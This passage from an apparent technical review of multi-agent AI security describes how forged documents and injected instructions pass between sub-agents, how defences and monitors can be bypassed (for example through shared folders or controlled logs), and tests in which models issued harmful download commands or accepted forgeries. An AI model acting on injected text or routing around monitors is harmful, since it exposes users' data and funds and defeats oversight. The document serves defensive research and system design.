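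They have not tested this idea. Testing it would require forcing or forbidding one check while keeping the delegation the same. The turn counts are weak evidence for it because the delegating orchestrator in Claude Code had lost its file tools and could check a record only by asking a sub-agent again.

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) is a more controlled test of what a handover loses. Models were given sets of web pages about fictional subjects, in which every page repeated a claim from one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognised the weak sourcing in 97 of 100 sets. But when it had to answer from its own summary, without the pages, it presented the claim as established in 76 of 100 cases. Adding GPT-4o's own verdict on the sourcing as a separate label reduced this to 3 cases.

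Labels from a better model also worked for cheaper models. With labels from Claude Opus, four OpenAI models presented none of 400 weak claims as established and accepted all 384 well-supported ones. They were only following the labels. When Jiao and colleagues used a labeller that made mistakes, the models accepted the weak claim in 159 of the 164 cases it mislabelled, so the safety of such a system depends on the labeller.

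Each of these handovers carried a single claim. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reliably tracing individual claims through long chains of summaries, memories and messages is an unsolved problem.

### How errors spread, and how to stop them

In a simulation, Wang and Mannby had an attacker talk a worker agent into a wrong answer. The worker then reported to an aggregator, a model that uses other agents' reports. The aggregator saw neither the attack nor the source. The five models tested as aggregators, which included GPT-5.5 and Opus 5, repeated the worker's error in 751 of the 757 trials where it had been fooled and made no errors in the 780 trials where it was honest.

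The first figure is a poor measure of the aggregators' judgement, because they had nothing to compare the report with. When they also had the source, they made no errors in 780 trials, although the attacker still fooled the workers as often as before.

The researchers also tried three defences on 40 tasks in a real harness, where delegation had led to 15 errors. Errors fell to three when the sub-agent had to quote the original record, to one with a verifier told only that the folder might be unreliable, and to none when the orchestrator read the record itself. The samples are too small to rank these defences, and the tests don't show how many genuine corrections such a verifier would reject.

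Some designs protect against prompt injection by keeping untrusted text away from the agent that holds the tools. Having the orchestrator read the record conflicts with these designs. A developer could instead give the record to a strong verifier that has no tools and can return only a yes or no.

### Is a system only as safe as its weakest agent?

Wang and Mannby conclude that a weak sub-agent lowers the safety of the whole system, but their results support a narrower claim. On the gloss, the Claude Code system did almost as badly as Haiku alone. On the stacked forgeries, its error rate was 42%, roughly midway between Opus 5's 1% and Haiku's 76%.

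On the stacked forgeries, 57 of the system's 75 errors concerned facts that Haiku had also got wrong alone. That is almost exactly the overlap expected by chance, so the system did not simply inherit Haiku's mistakes. Part of the reason is that results vary between runs. When the researchers repeated a measurement on the same fact, the two results differed 13% of the time. Testing the weak model alone can therefore show that the system is at risk, but it may not show which facts the system will get wrong.

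Some forgeries fooled strong models even when the models read the files themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the forged correction in 172 of 180 trials when it read alone, and in all 180 when it delegated. It accepted 99 of the stacked forgeries alone and 122 when it delegated. Opus 5 accepted 31 forged corrections alone and 128 when it delegated to Haiku. The paper's headline figure of two errors in 1,080 trials for strong models reading alone excludes these cases.

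Opus 5 and Sol also accepted nearly every forged correction once the researchers removed both signs of forgery. Without those signs, a forged notice looks just like a genuine correction, so accepting it is hardly careless.

Even with a weak reader, the agents resisted explicit injected instructions in every arrangement tested, and the volume attack never worked in Codex. Delegation therefore does the most damage when a forgery is good enough to fool the weak reader but not the strong one.

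The weak agent's position matters too. In all these experiments, it stood between the evidence and the agent that made the decision. A weak mailer that receives an approved amount and can write only to the accounting department has much less opportunity to introduce a false belief.

### Are smaller models easier to fool?

"Weak" here means bad at spotting these forgeries, not small or less capable in general. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the orchestrator in the simple harness, the system made 98 errors in 180 trials when GPT-4o mini read the files, 118 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 148 with gpt-oss-20b. Yet gpt-oss-20b is the newest of the three and scores much higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo on standard reasoning tests.

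The ranking can even reverse. In a simulation with 18 models, Wang and Mannby presented false content either as a forged document or as another agent's unsupported assertion. The table shows how often five of the models switched to the false answer.

| Model | Forged document | Another agent's assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 28% |
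| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 51% |

The strongest models ignored bare assertions but were the easiest to mislead with something that looked like evidence.

Comparisons of resistance to prompt injection are just as mixed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models about 272,000 times. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests 19 models on command-line tasks, with attacks hidden in the files and program output they read. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for attackers who get 15 attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's results against its own automated attacker. The table compares a larger and a smaller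 model from the same family in each test.

| Test | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.5% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 1.3% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B: 22.0% | Llama 3.2 3B: 29.9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5: 26.3% | GPT-5 Nano: 8.4% |
| Schneier on Security, 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna: 43.9% |
| TechRepublic, OpenAI's attacker | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-5.6 Luna: 2.94% |

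The last two rows rank the same two models in opposite orders. Size doesn't predict the result consistently in other tests either. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) found that larger models were usually easier to hijack when ranking documents. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), attack success among Qwen 2.5 models rose with size up to 7 billion parameters, then fell slightly at 14 billion.

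A model's competence can help an attacker. GPT-5 often treated an injected instruction as a necessary step in its task and carried it out along with the user's request. It completed the user's request in 94.3% of attacked runs. GPT-5 Nano completed only 65% of tasks even without an attack, so some attacks may have failed because it wasn't able to carry out the injected instructions.

Training seems to matter more than size. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between a model's score on hard science questions and its resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The harness matters as well. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in a simple harness and replayed them in Claude Code or Codex, where only 102 worked. Some of the others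 might also have failed on a second try in the original harness.

A developer therefore has to test a reader on the kind of deception it will face. Terra accepted 58 glosses and Sol accepted none, but Terra resisted injections in search results and function calls slightly better than Sol, scoring 0.946 against 0.910 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A single test can mislead, as it would have with Haiku 4.5. In *LaunderBench*, Haiku presented only 2 of 100 weakly sourced claims as established, almost matching Opus. But when the wording was neutral and only the citations revealed a shared source, Haiku accepted 68 of 100 claims and Opus accepted none.

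### When every role runs on the same model

Using the strong model in every role nearly eliminated the errors that a weak reader had caused. But copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Sol accepted 172 of the 180 corrections, so a second Sol checking the first would probably accept most of them too.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this overlap on forecasting questions, with no attack. If the errors of *N* agents have an average correlation of *ρ*, the group is worth about

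*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent agents. For copies of the same model, *ρ* was 0.679, so ten copies were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies answered 67.6% of the questions correctly, no better than the 70.2% that a single agent achieved.

Copies can still catch some of one another's errors. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that teams of agents that wrote and reviewed code reduced security flaws by up to 50% overall. But some kinds of flaw became more common with each round of review, because the writer kept introducing them and the reviewers grew overconfident.

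Using models from different companies helps less than expected. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that such models choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. One possible reason is that developers train many models on the outputs of a few leading ones, a method known as *distillation*.

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures shared weakness as the number of different attacks needed to break a chosen share of a group of models, divided by the size of the group. For a group of ten models, the score is 0.1 if one attack breaks them all and 1 if each needs its own attack. When the researchers trained 20 image classifiers on labels from one teacher, fewer attacks broke 85% of the group, although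 each classifier was about as easy to attack individually as before. Groups of language models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Opus also had lower estimated scores than the groups of models they came from.

Attacks also transfer unevenly between models. In tests by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A strong second model can therefore stop many attacks that fool a weak one, but a weak second model adds little protection against an attacker who can fool the strong one.

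Whether the weak model makes the system worse depends on how the developer combines their verdicts. Suppose both models read the supplier's notice themselves, and an attacker can fool them with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. If the company changes the account number only when both accept the notice, then

Pr(attack succeeds) ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂),

so the system is at least as safe as its stronger reader, even if their errors are related. If acceptance by either is enough, the probability is at least max(*p*₁, *p*₂), and the system is no safer than its weaker reader. Requiring both to accept also means that the company will reject more genuine notices.

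## How can a composed system be checked as a whole?

Components that pass their own tests can still fail together, so developers also need to test the whole system. If it fails, they need to know whether combining the components caused the failure. If a single agent would have failed in the same way, changing how the components are connected won't help.

### Did the combination cause the failure?

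Yang and colleagues reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and distinguished four ways interaction can contribute to a failure. Their basic test is to remove the interaction and see whether the failure remains.

| Kind of effect | Without the interaction | Example in the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The failure is about as likely | The reader misreads a blurred amount |
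| Amplified | The failure is still possible, but rarer or less harmful | The orchestrator saves the wrong amount in shared memory, and later summaries repeat it |
| Composition-induced | The failure disappears | A line from a supplier's file travels through the reader's report to the mailer, which emails the summary to a stranger |
| Structurally multi-agent | The question no longer makes sense | Two agents that should approve payments independently copy each other |

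To test the third example, the developer can rerun the system on the same malicious file, replacing only the reader's report with a fixed, harmless one. If the mailer stops writing to the stranger, the failure depended on the original report.

The label also depends on what the developer compares the system with. The reader has no email tool and the mailer never opens a supplier's file, so neither can cause this leak alone, and separate tests would miss it. But the original single agent could both open files and send email, so it could have leaked the same data. The developer can compare the system with its separate parts to find out whether component tests are enough, and with the single agent to find out whether dividing the work made the system less safe.

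Removing one of the two approvers would also remove the rule that both must agree, so the developer should keep both and change the link between them, for example by hiding each approver's verdict from the other. If they then disagree more often about forged invoices, their earlier agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. They may also agree because they run on the same model, which the developer can test by switching one of them to a different model.

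### What 44 evaluations left out

Yang and colleagues audited the 44 works in their collection that mainly evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Of these, 21 studied failures that could also affect a single agent, but only six, including Arora and colleagues' tests of agent teams, compared a team with a single agent. The other 15 show that an attack can succeed against a team, but not whether using a team made the attack worse.

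There were also 36 works on effects with no single-agent equivalent, some of which are among the 21. Only 12 of the 36 varied the relation they were studying. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment by Arif and colleagues as an example of a good control. It tests the fragments of a harmful prompt both separately and together, so it can show that the harm comes from the combination.

Thirteen works calculated an attack success rate, but they counted different events. Suppose a developer runs the invoice assistant ten times, with ten malicious files per run, and one file succeeds in each run. The success rate is 10% per file and 100% per run. Yang and colleagues recommend stating the unit and defining success, because readers can't otherwise compare the rates.

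Twenty works recorded full traces of what the agents did, but only one also reported which events depended on which. A trace might show that one agent opened a malicious file and another later emailed a stranger, but that order doesn't prove the file caused the email. To check, the developer would have to follow the file's text from one agent to the next and then repeat the run without it.

In 42 of the 44 works, the same agents took part throughout. In the other two, the system could start a limited number of new agents under one administrator. The evaluations therefore provide little evidence about systems that unfamiliar agents can join, or about how to withdraw an agent's access.

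Even a comparison with a single agent can mislead if several things change at once, as they did in Hagag and colleagues' experiments. Yang and colleagues advise changing one feature at a time where possible and reporting any other features that changed with it.

### Checking a new skill against the installed set

The earliest check can take place before the agent runs. Wang and colleagues designed one for installing skills, using the eight capabilities and ten forbidden combinations from their study of ClawHub. Let *U* be the combined capabilities of the skills already installed and *N* those of the new skill. The checker looks for every forbidden combination *f* such that

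*f* ⊆ *U* ∪ *N* and *f* ⊄ *U*,

meaning that the new skill completes a combination that the installed skills did not already have. The checker blocks the installation if any of these combinations is in the most severe category, and otherwise warns the user. A second mode compares the new skill with each installed skill in turn. It lists the risky pairs and the text from which the software inferred each capability.

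Both modes took less than a millisecond per installation on the full collection of 1,520 skills. This is fast enough to run the check at every installation, but it misses several kinds of problems.

It can find only the ten listed combinations, and only if the software has labelled the skills correctly. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the software's labels and a language model's was 0.50 for sending data over the network, but averaged only 0.17 across the eight capabilities.

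The condition *f* ⊄ *U* creates another gap. Suppose a user has already installed a skill that can both read files and send data. The first mode will never warn about that combination again, even if the user adds more file-reading skills. This could happen often, since 57% of the skills contained a forbidden combination on their own. The second mode can still list new pairs, but it doesn't block them.

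The checker also cannot determine whether the agent will read untrusted content, whether data can pass between two skills, or whether the model will misuse the skills.

False alarms are another problem. Wang and colleagues' rules put credential theft in the most severe category, and 13,568 pairs of skills matched the rule for it. The checker would therefore block at least 6.4% of all pairs in which each skill had passed individually. But when an auditor examined 20 of these matches, only five were real risks. Wang and colleagues measured the checker's speed but not whether it prevents harm. They recommend using it alongside scans of individual skills and limits at run time.

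### Limits on delegated authority

An installation check covers what a set of skills could do, but an orchestrator decides during each task what to ask of its sub-agents. Yang and colleagues illustrate the danger with an attack from Jha and colleagues' work on control-flow hijacking, in which trusted agents relay text from outside the system to an agent that can run code or send email. Each handover may look valid to the agent that receives it. The violation becomes clear only when someone traces where the instruction came from and whose authority it used.

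A developer can limit the damage by giving each sub-agent only the permissions that its subtask needs and that the orchestrator may pass on:

permissions(sub-agent) ⊆ needed(subtask) ∩ delegable(orchestrator).

An orchestrator can be allowed to pass on different permissions from those it can use itself. In the invoice assistant, the harness could let the orchestrator authorise one email to the accounting department but let only the mailer send it. An injected instruction that reached the orchestrator could then change the summary but not the recipient.

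Wang and colleagues describe a related approach that attaches a set of permitted capabilities to each piece of data. When tools use the data in sequence, the software keeps only the capabilities permitted at every step, so no step can add authority. FIDES's labels similarly restrict who may read combined data.

The handover should also record who requested the task, what it was for and where the information came from. Suppose the mailer receives a request to write to a new address. If the record shows that the address came from a supplier's file and not from the employee, the harness can refuse. Without the record, the harness could not distinguish this request from one the employee made.

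Evidence for these methods is still thin. Yang and colleagues cite two examples, which they describe as early steps. Agentic JWT ties authorisation to the user's intent and the current workflow, and SentinelAgent checks intent along a chain of delegations. Preserving a request's purpose and origin when a model rewrites it remains difficult, as does withdrawing authority that has already spread. These checks also cannot detect a false amount in an email that the mailer has permission to send.

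### Testing the system that people will use

Before release, a developer should attack the complete system, configured with the models, skills, permissions and connections it will have in use. Tests of a similar system can be misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 began a harmful download in every trial of one of Wang and colleagues' set-ups, but it attempted no harmful action in 24 trials of another, which had shorter skill files and different forbidden combinations.

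Replacing the model can also change the result. Claude Opus 4 did not attempt the download in any of nine trials. After Anthropic retired that model, Wang and colleagues tested Opus 4.7, which issued the download command in eight of nine. They had also isolated the test environment more strictly by then, so the new model may not explain the whole difference. Still, when a supplier retires a model, the developer may have to retest the system even if nothing else in it has changed.

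New skills, permissions and connections require new tests. Ten optional skills can form 1,024 different sets, and testing every set thoroughly is impractical. The developer can instead test the set in use and repeat the tests whenever it changes. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a list of risks from a software security organisation, supports this by recommending that production systems fix each skill's exact contents and stop skills from updating while the agent runs. It also recommends rescanning installed skills as scanners improve.

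Testing the whole system can reveal failures that nobody predicted, but only under the conditions tested. If 100 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. An attacker who adapts to the defences may succeed more often.

The final result may also not show how close an attack came to succeeding. Suppose 100 malicious files cause no leaks in either of two versions of the invoice assistant. In one version, the reader's yes-or-no format stops every injected instruction. In the other, 90 instructions reach the mailer and only the rule about recipients stops them, so one mistake in that rule would expose the system. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring each stage of an attack. They also recommend reporting performance on harmless tasks separately, since a system could prevent every leak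 by refusing every task.

### Watching every route while the system runs

Yang and colleagues consider a defence incomplete if it blocks one route to a harmful result but leaves another open. The invoice assistant shows how this can happen:

```
supplier's file --> reader ---- report ----> orchestrator ---> mailer
                      |                                          ^
                      +-------- shared working folder -----------+
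```

Suppose the developer replaces the reader's free-text report with a yes or no, so injected text can no longer reach the mailer through the report. A reader created without a tool list may still be able to write files, and if the mailer can open files in the shared folder, the text can get through that way. The developer has to trace every route from untrusted text to a protected action and check that each is blocked. Removing the blocked connection from a diagram makes the remaining routes easier to see, but only if the diagram includes every shared file, memory and tool.

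Monitoring has a similar limit, because a monitor can detect only what it observes. A monitor that checks the reader's reports may not flag a believable account number. One that covers the whole system could detect that the number came from an unverified file and then appeared in a payment. However, a central monitor may receive only summaries, and it gathers sensitive information in one place. An attacker who controls the monitor or its logs can hide the rest of the attack.

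Some systems in Yang and colleagues' review look for suspicious agents or unusual message patterns after an attack has begun to spread. SAIGuard instead predicts how a message would change the receiving agents' state and can block the message before delivery. Maris checks messages and tool calls against formal policies, but only those that pass through its monitors. An agent that could write directly to a shared folder might bypass the monitors.

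The review compares these defences by what they observe and assume, rather than ranking them by success rate. Yang and colleagues conclude that protecting one agent or filtering one message is not evidence that the whole system is safe.

### Repairing the damage

Stopping an attack does not undo its effects. Suppose the invoice assistant accepts a forged notice of a supplier's new bank account, and an employee discovers the mistake a month later. Deleting the notice prevents the assistant from reading it again, but the false account number may remain in the supplier database, an agent's long-term memory and the payments scheduled for next week. The company may also have already sent money to that account.

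To recover, the company has to find everything that came from the notice, revoke any access the attacker gained, and restore the correct information. It then has to confirm that new payments go to the right account. A log showing only that an agent changed the database would not identify the notice as the source. The system has to record where information came from as it works, because investigators may not be able to reconstruct this afterwards.

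Sub-agents make it harder to recover from an attack if they pass memories or permissions to agents they start. Revoking the first agent's credentials may not affect credentials that later agents have already received. Yang and colleagues find that researchers have studied how attacks spread much more than how to recover from them, and that few evaluations test recovery directly.

Removing a malicious skill doesn't always end the attack. According to OWASP, some malicious skills write instructions into an agent's memory or identity file, where they remain after the user uninstalls the skill. A skill can also schedule a program that continues to run on the computer. OWASP's checklist for a confirmed malicious skill includes isolating affected agents, revoking credentials and looking for signs that the attack has spread, but it has no step for restoring altered memory files.

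A developer can rehearse recovery from an attack by placing a harmless, distinctive false fact in a test file, letting the system process it, and trying to find and correct every copy. If the false fact appears in a later task, the repair has failed. The rehearsal won't cover effects outside the developer's control, such as an email that a customer has already read.

### What OWASP and NIST ask for

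OWASP's June 2026 draft guidance covers many of the controls that individual skills need. Under the draft, each skill should declare the files, network addresses and tools it uses, and software should enforce those limits. Each skill should have its own restricted credentials rather than share all of the agent's access. Organisations should approve skills before installation and keep an inventory of their versions, who installed them and when they were last scanned. They should also log what skills do and be able to revoke them, including when the employee who installed them leaves.

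A checker like Wang and colleagues' could get the list of skills it needs from the inventory. But none of the draft's preventive measures involves testing installed skills together, even though OWASP warns on its project page that most agents in production meet all three conditions of the lethal trifecta. OWASP published version 1.0 on 17 August 2026, according to the security company Adversa AI.

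The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a request for information on agent security on 8 January 2026, and comments closed on 9 March. OWASP's project page describes it as the US government's first formal request specifically about agent security risks. Captain Compliance's *NIST Launches Landmark AI Agent Standards Initiative* reports a second request, on a paper about agent identity and authorisation, with responses due by 2 April. It also describes plans for meetings with different industries from April, followed by technical guidelines and reference designs.

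The law firm Pillsbury summarises the priorities as making agents work together, managing their identities and securing them. Identity and authorisation matter especially for delegation, because the mailer can safely act on another agent's request only if the harness can verify which agent made it and what that agent was allowed to ask for.
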